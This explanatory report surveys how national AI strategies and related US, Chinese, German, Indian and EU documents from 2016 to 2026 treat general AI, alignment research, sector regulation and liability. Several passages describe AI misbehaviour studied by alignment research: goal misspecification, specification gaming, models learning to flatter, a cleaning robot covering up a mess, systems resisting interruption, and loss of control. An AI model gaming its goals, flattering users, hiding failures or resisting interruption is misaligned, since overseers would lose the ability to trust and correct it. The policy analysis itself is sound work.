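# How national AI strategies treat advanced general AI, alignment research and sector-led regulation, 2016 to 2026

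## What a national AI strategy is and how to read one on advanced AI

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims and planned actions for artificial intelligence (AI). It usually includes plans for research funding and training, help for firms that want to use AI, and some work on ethics or regulation. It is usually not a law. Canada launched the first fully funded strategy in March 2017, and governments on every inhabited continent have since written their own.

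*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, counted 18 national AI strategies by November 2018. It defined a strategy as a set of coordinated government policies with the clear objective of maximising the benefits of AI for the economy and society and minimising the costs. Because the policies had to be coordinated, the survey left out the United States, which was funding AI research and removing regulatory barriers without an overarching plan. It also left out Russia. Nine of the 18 strategies included specific policies and funding, which ranged from under US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2 billion in South Korea. The other nine were guiding documents that set objectives for future policy.

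*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports, based on earlier work, that more than 60 countries had published a strategy by 2025. That figure is probably low. In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted 89 strategies at the end of 2023, only six of them from the least developed countries. Totals depend on what counts as a strategy, which Dutton noted may take the form of a website, a white paper, a task force report or a budget announcement.

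These totals don't measure how governments regard very capable AI. Research or industrial use received the most emphasis in 15 of Dutton's 18 strategies. Dutton sorted their contents into eight policy areas, none of which was the safety of advanced systems. The closest was "ethical AI standards", which covered ethics councils, new standards and research on explainable AI. Readers who want to know what a government thinks about machines as capable as people have to read its documents, either one at a time or, as some later studies have done, by coding many at once.

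### Which documents bind anyone

Governments set out their views on AI in several kinds of document, which carry different weight but are easy to quote as if they were equal.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. It binds companies and citizens as well as officials. The leading example is the EU AI Act, whose duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Those duties include risk assessments and transparency disclosures, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute.

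A national AI strategy does not bind companies. A minister who ignores it may face political consequences but breaks no law, and its funding depends on a budget providing the money. Stanford HAI therefore tells readers to treat its map of national strategies as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal government. The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, explains the limits of these orders in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). An order has the force of law when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. It cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated, and the next president can repeal it. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that the law did not oblige them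 to join a union. Clinton reversed the rule in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. AI policy can be reversed in the same way. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded earlier AI directives by executive order.

An advisory report comes from outside experts or a committee and binds nobody, including the government that asked for it. It can still strongly influence policy. The British government commissioned a review of the AI industry from Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, and many of the review's 18 recommendations went into the UK's strategy six months later. France based much of its 2018 strategy on a report by Cédric Villani. But a statement about superintelligence in such a report represents only its writers' view until the government adopts it.

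An ethics code is a list of principles, such as transparency or respect for privacy, that organisations promise to follow. It binds them only if a law, a contract or a regulator makes following it a condition of something else. Even a voluntary code can be closely tied to law. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, is meant to help companies comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

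A government may issue several of these documents on the same day. In July 2025 the White House released a strategy, the AI Action Plan, together with three executive orders. The plan stated aims for the whole field, while the orders gave agencies instructions on data centres, exports and government purchasing.

### Four matters to look for

A reader who wants to know how a government expects to deal with very capable AI can look for four things in its strategy. The most direct is its treatment of advanced general AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though governments define the term differently or leave it undefined. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at most tasks.

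In US government documents from late 2026, "superintelligence" can mean AI of any kind, so a search for the word will not find only documents about advanced AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new term has the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition includes spam filters. The order does not change the statute, which only Congress can do, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his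 science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Some federal departments use both terms, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old one.

Two narrower terms describe systems that already exist. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products; a large language model is the usual example. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The first term can be confused with "general-purpose technology", which economists, and UNCTAD, apply to AI as a whole. They mean that AI, like electricity, has uses throughout the economy, so a strategy that uses the phrase may not discuss general-purpose models at all.

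The next thing to look for is alignment research, which studies how to train AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, and how to check whether they do. Alignment is hard to guarantee because developers train a modern model on examples and feedback rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The model may learn something close to what they wanted that differs from it in new situations. For example, if people reward a model for answers they like, it may learn to flatter them. Policy analysts also use "alignment" in another sense. The "strategic alignment" in Azin and Zandhessami's title is the fit between a government's goals and the policies it picks to reach them.

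A national strategy also has to settle who regulates AI. Under sector-led regulation, existing regulators in fields such as medicine, finance and transport apply their own rules to AI. A cross-sector law, such as the EU AI Act, sets rules for all industries. The argument for sector-led regulation is that a medical regulator, for example, already knows what harms patients and has powers to act. The approach is weaker for general-purpose models, because the same model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a car, and none of the three regulators oversees the company that made it. A cross-sector law can regulate that company, but it needs definitions that suit very different uses.

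The last topic covers liability and fairness. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. An injured person must show that someone was careless to succeed in a negligence claim, but does not have to prove fault under strict liability. If a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour, the patient may face a doctor, a hospital, a software firm and the developer of the underlying model, each blaming another. Fairness in these documents mostly means that a system does not treat groups of people differently without justification, as a recruitment tool would if it marked down women with the same qualifications as men. Both subjects are a useful comparison because they don't require AI to be especially advanced, so a government can say a good deal about them without having given any thought to AGI.

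### Three dangers under the word "safety"

Strategies often treat three dangers as one, although they have different causes and need different remedies. One way to separate them is to ask whether the system does what its user wants.

Misuse occurs when a person uses a capable model to cause harm, for example by getting its help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The remedies are to limit access, secure the model, and train it to refuse such requests. A 2025 report commissioned by California's governor warns about biological and nuclear misuse.

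Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its users and developers do not want, and people can no longer correct, limit or stop it. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Limiting who may use the model would do little to reduce this danger. Addressing it requires alignment research, close monitoring, and perhaps a decision not to build certain systems.

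Harm from AI systems now in use is more ordinary. A recruitment tool discriminates or diagnostic software makes a mistake, usually without anyone intending it, and the owner can switch the system off. Liability rules, discrimination law and competent regulators can deal with much of this harm.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. Both terms describe the scale of the harm, which either misuse or loss of control could cause. A government that writes of "catastrophic risks" may therefore be thinking only of terrorists, and one that promises "safe AI" may be thinking only of faulty products. A typical phrase, from UNCTAD's overview, is "safe, trustworthy, transparent and accountable AI", which could apply to any of the three dangers. If a strategy contains no more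 than that, readers can fairly conclude that the government is concerned about safety, but they can only guess whether that includes loss of control.

### Five levels of treatment

Documents also differ in how thoroughly they address a risk. Five levels of treatment measure this better than a yes-or-no comparison, which would count both a passing mention and a funded laboratory as "addressing" the risk. The sentences in the table are invented, and all concern loss of control.

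| Level | Invented sentence from a strategy |
|---|---|
| Absent | "We will help small firms adopt AI in farming and health care." |
| Named | "Some researchers fear that people could lose control of very capable AI." |
| Position stated | "The government regards loss of control over AI as a serious risk that deserves action now." |
| Task assigned | "The Ministry of Science will report by June on ways to keep advanced AI under human control." |
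| Money or legal duty | "The government will spend €40 million over four years on research into keeping advanced AI under human control." |

The rating "absent" applies to a whole document, including its footnotes, so no single sentence can prove it. The sentence in the table is only an example of the text such a strategy might contain. A position does not have to express concern, so a government that dismisses human-level AI as too remote to plan for ranks above one that only mentions the idea. The levels do not measure the amount of funding, so one million euros and one billion euros both reach the top level.

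Each matter needs its own rating. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, each with a responsible body and a due date. One task gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritize the cybersecurity of those systems. This clearly counts as "task assigned" under cybersecurity, but it should not be entered under alignment.

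### Why governments write strategies, and what silence means

What a strategy contains depends partly on why a government writes it. The most obvious reason is money. Dutton cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add US$13 trillion to economic activity by 2030, and governments want a share. France put €1.5 billion into its 2018 strategy, and the British government secured over £300 million of private investment as part of its own. Another reason is coordination. AI affects the work of the ministries of science, industry, education and trade, among others, and UNCTAD recommends that governments use a national strategy to get them to work together.

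Strategies are also signals to investors, voters and rival states. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, from Brookings, a Washington research institute, compares them to a used-car dealer's assurances. A dealer who calls a car reliable but prices it far below market value unintentionally hints at a hidden fault, while one who refuses to give a warranty gives the buyer reason to distrust the claim. The paper examines whether the government meant to convey each stated aim and whether other evidence about the country supported it. Aims for research and data passed both tests. The promise to use AI in public services often did not, because some countries lacked the conditions for it. Governments trying to attract investors also have little reason to dwell on catastrophe, so a short or cheerful passage about it is weak evidence of what officials believe.

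A strategy's silence on a subject is also weak evidence that the government is doing nothing about it. For ethics and governance, the Brookings analysts found the reverse of the public-services pattern, with signs of both in countries' actual conditions that the plans did not express. Their result is coarse because it sorts aims for groups of countries rather than for each government, but it fits the United States, which had no strategy in 2018 yet was funding a substantial amount of AI research through its military. US policy is now spread across several documents. A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the 2025 action plan, a national cyber strategy, and separate orders on state AI laws and on ideological bias in the AI models that government uses.

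Some of the strongest measures are newer than any strategy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Someone who read only the July 2025 action plan would not know about this deadline.

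## 2016 to 2018: the first strategies and their view of general AI

The United States took an official position on general AI in October 2016, five months before Canada launched the first funded national strategy. President Obama's White House released two documents together that month, both from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was a policy report, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was a plan for government-funded research. Neither was a national strategy in Dutton's sense or put any duty on companies, but between them they dealt with general AI more directly than most of the strategies that followed.

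### General AI and present policy

In the policy report, the Council distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation or playing a game, from general AI, "a notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Council saw a "broad chasm" between the two and agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer wrote in the covering letter that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years (before 2036). A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now". It also cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, though it took 40 years.

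The Council then described a fear that people had begun to raise about such systems. A sufficiently intelligent AI might design a better one, which would design an even better one, until machines were far beyond human understanding or control. In the worst case, humans would go extinct. The Council thought it far from certain that intelligence could grow explosively in this way, and just as plausible that machines would keep improving gradually even after surpassing humans.

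The Council concluded that concerns about super-intelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This counts as a stated position on the five levels of treatment.

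The government went further on one point, telling the departments on the Council's AI subcommittee to watch for important AI milestones. Officials had asked researchers how they would know that general AI was approaching, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the answers. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that works on the safety of very capable AI.) Some researchers would look for a single system that could do a wider range of loosely defined jobs, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method that replaced several specialised ones. The rest named particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one field to another.

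The government's 2023 research plan described something very like the second and third signs. It discussed foundation models, which developers train once on large amounts of data and can then adapt to law, health care or science. This was only seven years after the Council had placed general AI beyond a broad chasm, although a foundation model is not yet general AI in the Council's sense.

### Alignment in the research plan and its updates

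The 2016 research plan treated general AI partly as something to build. It made research on systems with the flexibility of human intelligence a priority for long-term federal investment, and the National Science and Technology Council cited how far off that goal was as a reason for sustained funding.

The same plan contains a short passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It starts from the possibility that AI systems will one day make substantial changes to their own software. This matters for safety because a test approves one version of a program, and a program that rewrites itself may no longer be the version that passed. The Council called for research on four responses:

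- self-monitoring designs, which check whether a system still behaves as its designers originally intended;
- confinement, which stops a system from getting out while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- sets of values that provably survive the system's changes to itself.

Elsewhere in the chapter, the Council listed among the main sources of risk "goal misspecification", in which the goals people program may differ from the goals they intended. This is the simplest form of the alignment problem, and the Council did not restrict it to future systems.

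The passage is remarkable for a government document of 2016, but it came with no funding. US agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the plan set priorities for such spending without dividing it up. It did not assign work on alignment to any agency or specify a sum for it. The plan's first recommendation was to develop a framework for carrying it out.

The first Trump administration updated the plan in 2019 and kept the passage on long-term safety word for word. The new text on safety was mostly about ways to fool or corrupt machine-learning systems, although it also called for methods of containing AI that would keep up with its capability. The update listed what agencies had done for safety since 2016: guidance on automated vehicles, three research programmes on attacks against AI systems, and a Defense Department commitment to lead in military ethics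 and AI safety. None of these concerned value learning or systems that modify themselves.

The Biden White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) dropped the heading. Its safety chapter has one part on building safe AI and another on securing it. In the first, the White House warned of "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or by other means. It also mentioned specification gaming, in which a system meets the numerical target people set without doing the task they wanted done. It wrote that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

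The 2023 text describes the danger more bluntly than the earlier ones but is vaguer about the remedy. In that passage, a general call for more work replaces the four lines of research from 2016. Alignment appears under security, where "metrics for goal alignment" is one of several open problems listed. The ethics chapter also asks for "values-aligned" design, but there the phrase refers to values such as privacy, equity and accountability and has little to do with loss of control.

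The phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence" also changed its meaning between editions. The 2016 section on it was about machines as versatile as people, while the corresponding section in 2023 was about existing foundation models such as GPT-4.

The plan may change again. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, from NITRD (the federal programme that coordinates computing research), collects the replies to an April 2025 request for advice on rewriting the 2023 version. Three months later, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new edition.

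### China, Canada, France and the Nordic countries

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three stages. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The target for the core AI industry rose from 150 billion yuan for 2020 to more than a trillion for 2030. The plan's more ambitious research aims included "brain-inspired intelligence" and AI that can learn autonomously.

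The opening chapter of China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls AI a disruptive technology that may disturb employment, law, personal privacy and international relations, among other things. The State Council aimed to minimise risk and ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". It also wanted China to be able to assess and control the security of AI by 2025.

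The text surrounding "controllable" gives little support for reading it as a reference to loss of control. In the first phrase, the thing to be controlled is the development of AI, which could mean simply that the state should be able to steer the industry. The State Council wrote that applications should be "secure and controllable" in a sentence about occupying the commanding heights of technology. These passages show that China's government took risk seriously from the start, but not that it was thinking about machines that people could not stop.

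Canada and France focused mainly on building capacity. Canada's 2017 strategy funded three new research institutes and efforts to attract and keep researchers, and Dutton put it among the strategies that deal almost exclusively with research and talent. France's €1.5 billion went to a national network of institutes, an open data policy, start-ups and large domestic firms. A reader can infer little from such a programme about what the government thinks AI will become. The programme could still support alignment research, because a publicly funded institute with some freedom may hire people who work on it. But that choice would be left to the researchers, so the government would earn no credit for it on the five levels.

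Finland's government set up a task force, whose first interim report was about making the country a world leader in applying AI. Norway also had a proposed strategy in circulation in 2018. A University of Oslo thesis that year compared the two proposals to find out how policymakers imagined AGI and its long-term consequences. It drew on the two texts, nine interviews, and other publications and legislative material, and its analysis alternated between this evidence and theories about how societies picture their future. Its premise was that a strategy contains a vision of what AI will be, which later guides how officials handle AGI, even if they wrote the strategy with simpler systems in mind.

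The thesis recommends that governments pay attention to how people develop AI as well as how they use it, choose their words for the technology and its risks carefully, and be humble about risks that are complex and uncertain. It also recommends that they bring social scientists and future generations into the discussion. The first recommendation fits Finland, since a country that aims to lead in applying AI can easily come to see its development as someone else's concern. Nine interviews in two countries are a weak basis for wider conclusions, and the thesis did not measure whether a strategy's wording affects later decisions.

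### How a definition can leave general AI out

The importance of wording is clearest in Germany. In the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the foreword includes a definition that sorts AI researchers into two groups. Those who work on "strong" AI hold that AI systems can have the same intellectual capabilities as people, or greater ones. Those who work on "weak" AI use mathematics and computer science to solve specific problems. The government then stated that its strategy followed the "weak" approach, and named five fields that this covered:

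- automated deduction and machine-based proofs;
- systems that store and apply expert knowledge;
- pattern recognition, including machine learning;
- robotics;
- interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures.

The government made this choice before setting out the rest of the strategy, including its goals, its plans for research and regulation, and about €3 billion of intended spending up to 2025. It promised responsible AI that would serve the good of society, but it had already defined that AI as a tool for specific problems. It did not argue in the definition that strong AI was impossible, remote or harmless, so readers can't tell whether officials had weighed the risk and found it small or had never discussed it.

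The American policy report draws nearly the same distinction between general and narrow AI but uses it differently. The Council estimated when general AI might arrive, described what people feared from it and said what the government should do. Unlike a definition of scope, this discussion makes claims that a critic can dispute, including the dates and the view that the same policies suit both cases.

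Germany had sensible reasons for its choice. Nobody could buy, fund or regulate a strong AI system in 2018, and a strategy meant to help small and medium-sized firms had to be about things they could use. The government also planned to develop the strategy further in early 2020, so it did not intend the text to last long.

Still, the definition had a weakness because it classified AI by what researchers were trying to do. A large language model comes out of pattern recognition and works through language, so its methods place it in two of the five fields. Yet it may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, which is hard to describe as solving a specific problem. If general AI emerges from methods on the "weak" list, nothing in a strategy organised this way requires anyone to notice. The definition therefore made it harder to anticipate the largest of the future developments,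 although the same foreword asks for such developments, "including opportunities and risks", to be anticipated as far as possible.

### Why governments left rules to existing regulators

The first strategies were also cautious about new law. In its policy report, the National Science and Technology Council noted that AI mostly reaches the public inside products, such as cars and aircraft, that already have safety rules. It recommended that regulators first ask which risks AI adds to a product and which it removes, since a self-driving car may introduce new faults but also prevent the mistakes of tired drivers. If existing rules cover the risk, regulators should then ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. Where a change would raise costs or slow down useful products, they should look for a cheaper version that protects the public equally well.

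The White House had asked the public for comments that summer and received 161. According to the Council, the commenters broadly agreed that sweeping rules for AI would be unwise for the time being, and that the aims and structure of existing regulation were sufficient if agencies adapted it where necessary. The commenters were not a cross-section of the public, and they included companies that would have to obey new rules. The Council added its own condition that agencies have technical experts on their staff, including senior ones. Its model was the Department of Transportation, which was building expertise, providing places to test automated vehicles and drones, and preparing rules that would allow more uses as evidence of safety accumulated.

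Britain came to a similar view in 2018. A House of Lords committee on AI advised against a general law on AI at that stage and thought existing sector regulators were best placed to decide what their fields needed. The government agreed and defended this approach at greater length in later years.

China's 2017 plan set dates for AI-specific rules, with the first regulations in some areas due by 2020, an initial body of AI laws by 2025 and a more complete one by 2030. The German government committed only to examining whether its legal framework needed further development.

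There was a good case for having existing regulators oversee AI in cars and medical devices, and there still is, but the case is weaker for general AI. The Council's procedure applies "if a risk falls within the bounds of an existing regulatory regime", and in 2016 no agency was responsible for systems that might escape human control. Governments that relied on sector regulators and postponed the question of general AI therefore left nobody responsible for it, except for the officials the United States had asked to watch for milestones.

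### The case for waiting, and the reply

The replies to the White House request contain most of the arguments for putting off the question of general AI. MIRI published a selection of the replies that dealt with safety and the long term, so the selection isn't representative of all respondents, but it includes some who disagreed with MIRI.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that it was not clear a runaway AI was possible, and that officials should not speak as if there were a known danger when no one could quantify the risk. He also thought the private sector was ahead of government on the question and gave the newly founded OpenAI as an example. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that fears of rogue AI misunderstand what AI is, because they assume that machines can acquire a will and a consciousness. It held that the real problem is people who use AI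 badly.

Scientific societies worried about the effects of alarm over AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and warned against curtailing research because of false perceptions. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery said that exaggerated belief in AI leads people to use it carelessly, and that later disappointment can turn the public against the research.

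In an interview with *Wired*, Obama argued that there would be warning before general AI arrived. He said it was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it prudent to have benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it emerged over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

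The Chamber's argument is the weakest of these, because the alignment problem does not depend on consciousness. The goal misspecification described in the research plan requires only a machine that pursues what its programmers wrote down instead of what they meant. Hagemann was right that nobody could quantify the risk, but the claim that it was negligible could not be quantified either.

Waiting for warning signs is safe only if the time between the signs and the arrival of general AI is at least as long as the time it takes to learn how to control it. Obama's argument depends on this condition, but he did not compare the two periods. The research plan gives some idea of how long the learning can take. The Council quoted an earlier finding that the time from first concept to successful market "is often measured in decades", with the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples. Both had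 their foundations in the 1960s and needed more than 30 years of further work. The policy report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. If control took 30 years to work out and general AI came in 2040, the research should have begun by 2010.

The Council used these examples to justify spending on AI research in general but did not apply them to safety, as several respondents did. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers work early on aligning AI with its users' values, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the concern, listed four topics on which he thought work could start at once: how to supervise a system when human feedback is scarce, how to build one that does not resist interruption,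 how to stop a system from finding destructive shortcuts to its goal, and how to infer what people want from imperfect behaviour.

One fair objection is that the Web and deep learning are famous cases with long histories, and they show how long a technology takes to reach a mass market, which safety research does not need to do. Early work may also be wasted if nobody knows what general AI will look like. The 2016 passage on alignment focused on software that rewrites itself, but the systems that worried governments in 2023 had learned from enormous quantities of text, and proofs that values survive self-modification had little bearing on them. Still, Bostrom's third topic is what the White House called specification gaming seven years later, so at least some of the early agenda addressed the right problem.

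The disagreement is ultimately about whether work on present systems prepares people for future ones. The Council assumed that it does when it wrote that the same policies would serve in either case. A respondent from X, the research arm of Google's parent company, supported this view, writing that the problems safety researchers had identified, such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it, were the right ones to work on for making better products now. AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence but called for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering, arguing that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine.

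Andrew Critch of MIRI thought the difference was large. He wrote that machine-learning researchers had made rapid progress by building something to see what would happen, but that nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. He argued that researchers needed a theory good enough to reason about the machine before anyone switched it on, even for testing. If he was right, no amount of experience with cars and diagnostic software would provide that theory, and the research on longer-term capabilities, which the Council mentioned in half a sentence, was the most important part of its policy.

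## 2018 to 2021: liability and fairness in strategies and early rules

While governments put off general AI, they began to consider who should pay when an AI system already in use hurts someone, and how such a system could treat people fairly. India's strategy of June 2018 briefly discusses both. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI and a report on liability on the same day. That November the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told them how to approach rules for AI. None of these documents changed liability law, but they show what officials thought was wrong with it.

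### Why it is hard to prove who caused a harm

A claim for compensation usually traces the harm back to something a person did. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains why this is difficult with AI. An autonomous system performs a task without anyone specifying every step, so when a step causes harm, there may be no person who chose it and whose conduct a court can call careless. Some systems also keep learning after they are sold, so the version that caused the harm may differ from the one the manufacturer tested.

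The opacity of machine-learning models makes it hard to find evidence of what caused an error. In conventional software, an expert can often find the line of code responsible. A machine-learning model computes its output from a very large number of values adjusted during training, and these rarely correspond to rules that anyone wrote. Injured people therefore need costly experts to examine the model and its data, and they may not get access to either unless the company they are suing cooperates. If several firms supplied the sensors, software and data, the victims may not know which company to sue.

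### One missed patient under three kinds of liability

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses AI software for triage, deciding how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A woman arrives with early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software gives her a low priority, the nurse accepts the rating, and she dies after waiting five hours. Her family could try three kinds of claim that the Commission described in general terms.

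| Claim | Whom the family sues | What the family must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The hospital or its staff | Someone was careless, and the carelessness caused her death |
| Product liability | The company that made the software | The software was defective, and the defect caused her death |
| Strict liability for a risky activity | Whoever the law makes answerable for the risk, probably the hospital | The activity caused her death |

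The negligence claim is likely to fail because nobody was obviously careless. The hospital chose software that had done well in tests, trained its staff and monitored the results, and the nurse followed the procedure. The family could argue that she should have overruled the rating, but the Commission thought it was unclear when a person relying on AI would be at fault. A nurse who had to reassess every patient would gain little from the software. The family could also accuse the developer of careless testing, but the developer holds the records they would need to prove it.

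Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer had to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it had been careful. A product was defective if it did not provide the safety that the public was entitled to expect, which was hard to apply to software that was right most of the time. If sepsis-detection software missed two in every 100 patients with sepsis and nurses working alone missed five, one missed patient would not show that the software was defective. The producer could also argue that stand-alone software was a service and not a product, or that the software had picked up the fault from a hospital's patients after the sale.

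Under strict liability, it would not matter how careful the hospital was or how well the software performed on average. But a legislature first has to decide that an activity is risky enough to justify it, and the Commission's examples of existing strict liability were motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear power plants, so the family would probably need a new law. They would still have to prove that the delay killed her. If 30 in 100 such patients die even with prompt treatment, the hospital can reply that she might have been one of them. The same argument is available against all three claims.

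### What India, the EU and the United States proposed

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) would have left the family with the hardest of these claims. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, presented its ideas as "one possible framework" with four parts:

- a negligence test instead of strict liability, with developers assessing possible damage at every stage of their work;
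- safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability, or limit it, if they had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the product;
- proportionate damages, so that each company would pay only for its own share of the harm;
- an actual-harm rule, so that nobody could sue over speculative damage or a fear of future damage.

NITI Aayog argued that the debate should move from who is liable to which component failed and how to prevent the next failure. It pointed to airlines, which had become safe because investigators studied every accident in detail. This is a good argument for investigating AI accidents, but not for a negligence test. Aircraft are one of the Commission's examples of strict liability, so a country can have both strict liability and thorough investigations.

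The proposal on damages matters most when one of the liable parties cannot pay. Suppose a court awards the family €1 million and finds the software company 80 percent responsible and the hospital 20 percent, but the software company is bankrupt. With proportionate damages, the family gets €200,000. With joint and several liability, they can collect the full €1 million from the hospital, which then has to try to recover €800,000 from the bankrupt company. Either way, the €800,000 loss falls on someone who was not responsible for it, and NITI Aayog's proposal puts it on the victim. The proposal is easier to defend in the situations NITI Aayog emphasised, where someone used the AI in an unexpected or prohibited way. A developer that sold triage software for adults has good reason to object to paying for harm caused when a hospital used it on infants.

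European advisers took nearly the opposite view. The Commission set up the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) recommends strict liability for technology, such as robots in public spaces, that can typically cause significant harm outside private settings. Liability would fall on the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from running the system. Producers would remain liable for defects that appeared after the sale if they still controlled the updates.

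Several of the group's recommendations would help the family even without strict liability:

- A hospital that uses software in place of a human assistant would answer for it as it answers for its staff. Once software outperforms people, the standard would be comparable software, so doing better than nurses would no longer be a defence.
- Producers would have to build in logs where these are needed to reconstruct an accident. If the logs were missing, the court would presume the fact that they should have proved, unless the defendant could disprove it.
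- If companies supplied parts of a single package and the family could show only that one part was to blame, all of them would be jointly and severally liable.

The logging rule is the most useful of these because it addresses opacity directly, by holding missing evidence against the company that could have kept it. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Bertolini and Episcopo criticise the group for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing who is liable. They also warn that the line between high-risk and low-risk applications may create legal uncertainty. The triage software, for example, is hard to classify because it can cause deaths but is nothing like a robot in a public street.

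The Commission was more cautious than its advisers. It asked for views on strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI with a risk profile like that of cars or aircraft. For other AI, which it expected to be the large majority, it was considering only whether to ease the victim's burden of proving causation and fault. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) went further and called for strict liability for high-risk autonomous systems, with all operators jointly and severally liable. Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution was a request to the Commission, whose later proposals on AI liability and product liability took a different approach.

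The American guidance contains no comparable scheme. Vought (2020), director of the budget office, acknowledged in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (memo M-21-06) that how existing liability law applies to decisions made by AI "could be unclear in some instances". He told agencies to weigh the benefits and costs of any method of accountability, within their existing powers, but did not recommend one method over another.

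Vought was mainly concerned that agencies might regulate too much. He told them to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard", and to compare its risks with those of whatever it replaced. If an application reduced risk overall, the rules should presumably permit it. Software that misses two sepsis patients instead of five would pass this test, and it probably should, but the comparison doesn't help the family of a patient who dies because the software missed a case that a nurse would have caught. Vought gave detailed advice on whether to allow such software, but not on the separate question of whether to compensate its victims.

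The memo also continued the sector-led approach of 2016. Agencies with regulatory powers had until 17 May 2021 to submit plans listing their authority over AI, the barriers their rules created and any regulation they were considering.

### Alignment in the US memo

Like Germany's strategy, memo M-21-06 is about "narrow" AI. *Towards Responsible AI for All*, a follow-up to India's strategy, examines the ethics of narrow AI, according to OpenGov Asia. General AI was therefore outside the scope of both documents.

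Yet an appendix to the memo describes the problem that the 2016 research plan had called goal misspecification. Vought warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, its "pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", with unintended consequences, including for safety. He thought existing approaches to risk remained relevant, because delegating to people has some of the same dangers, but that AI might place new demands on those approaches. For higher-risk applications, the factors he told agencies to consider included what methods were available for controlling a system's capabilities when it failed. On the five levels of treatment, this counts as naming the problem.

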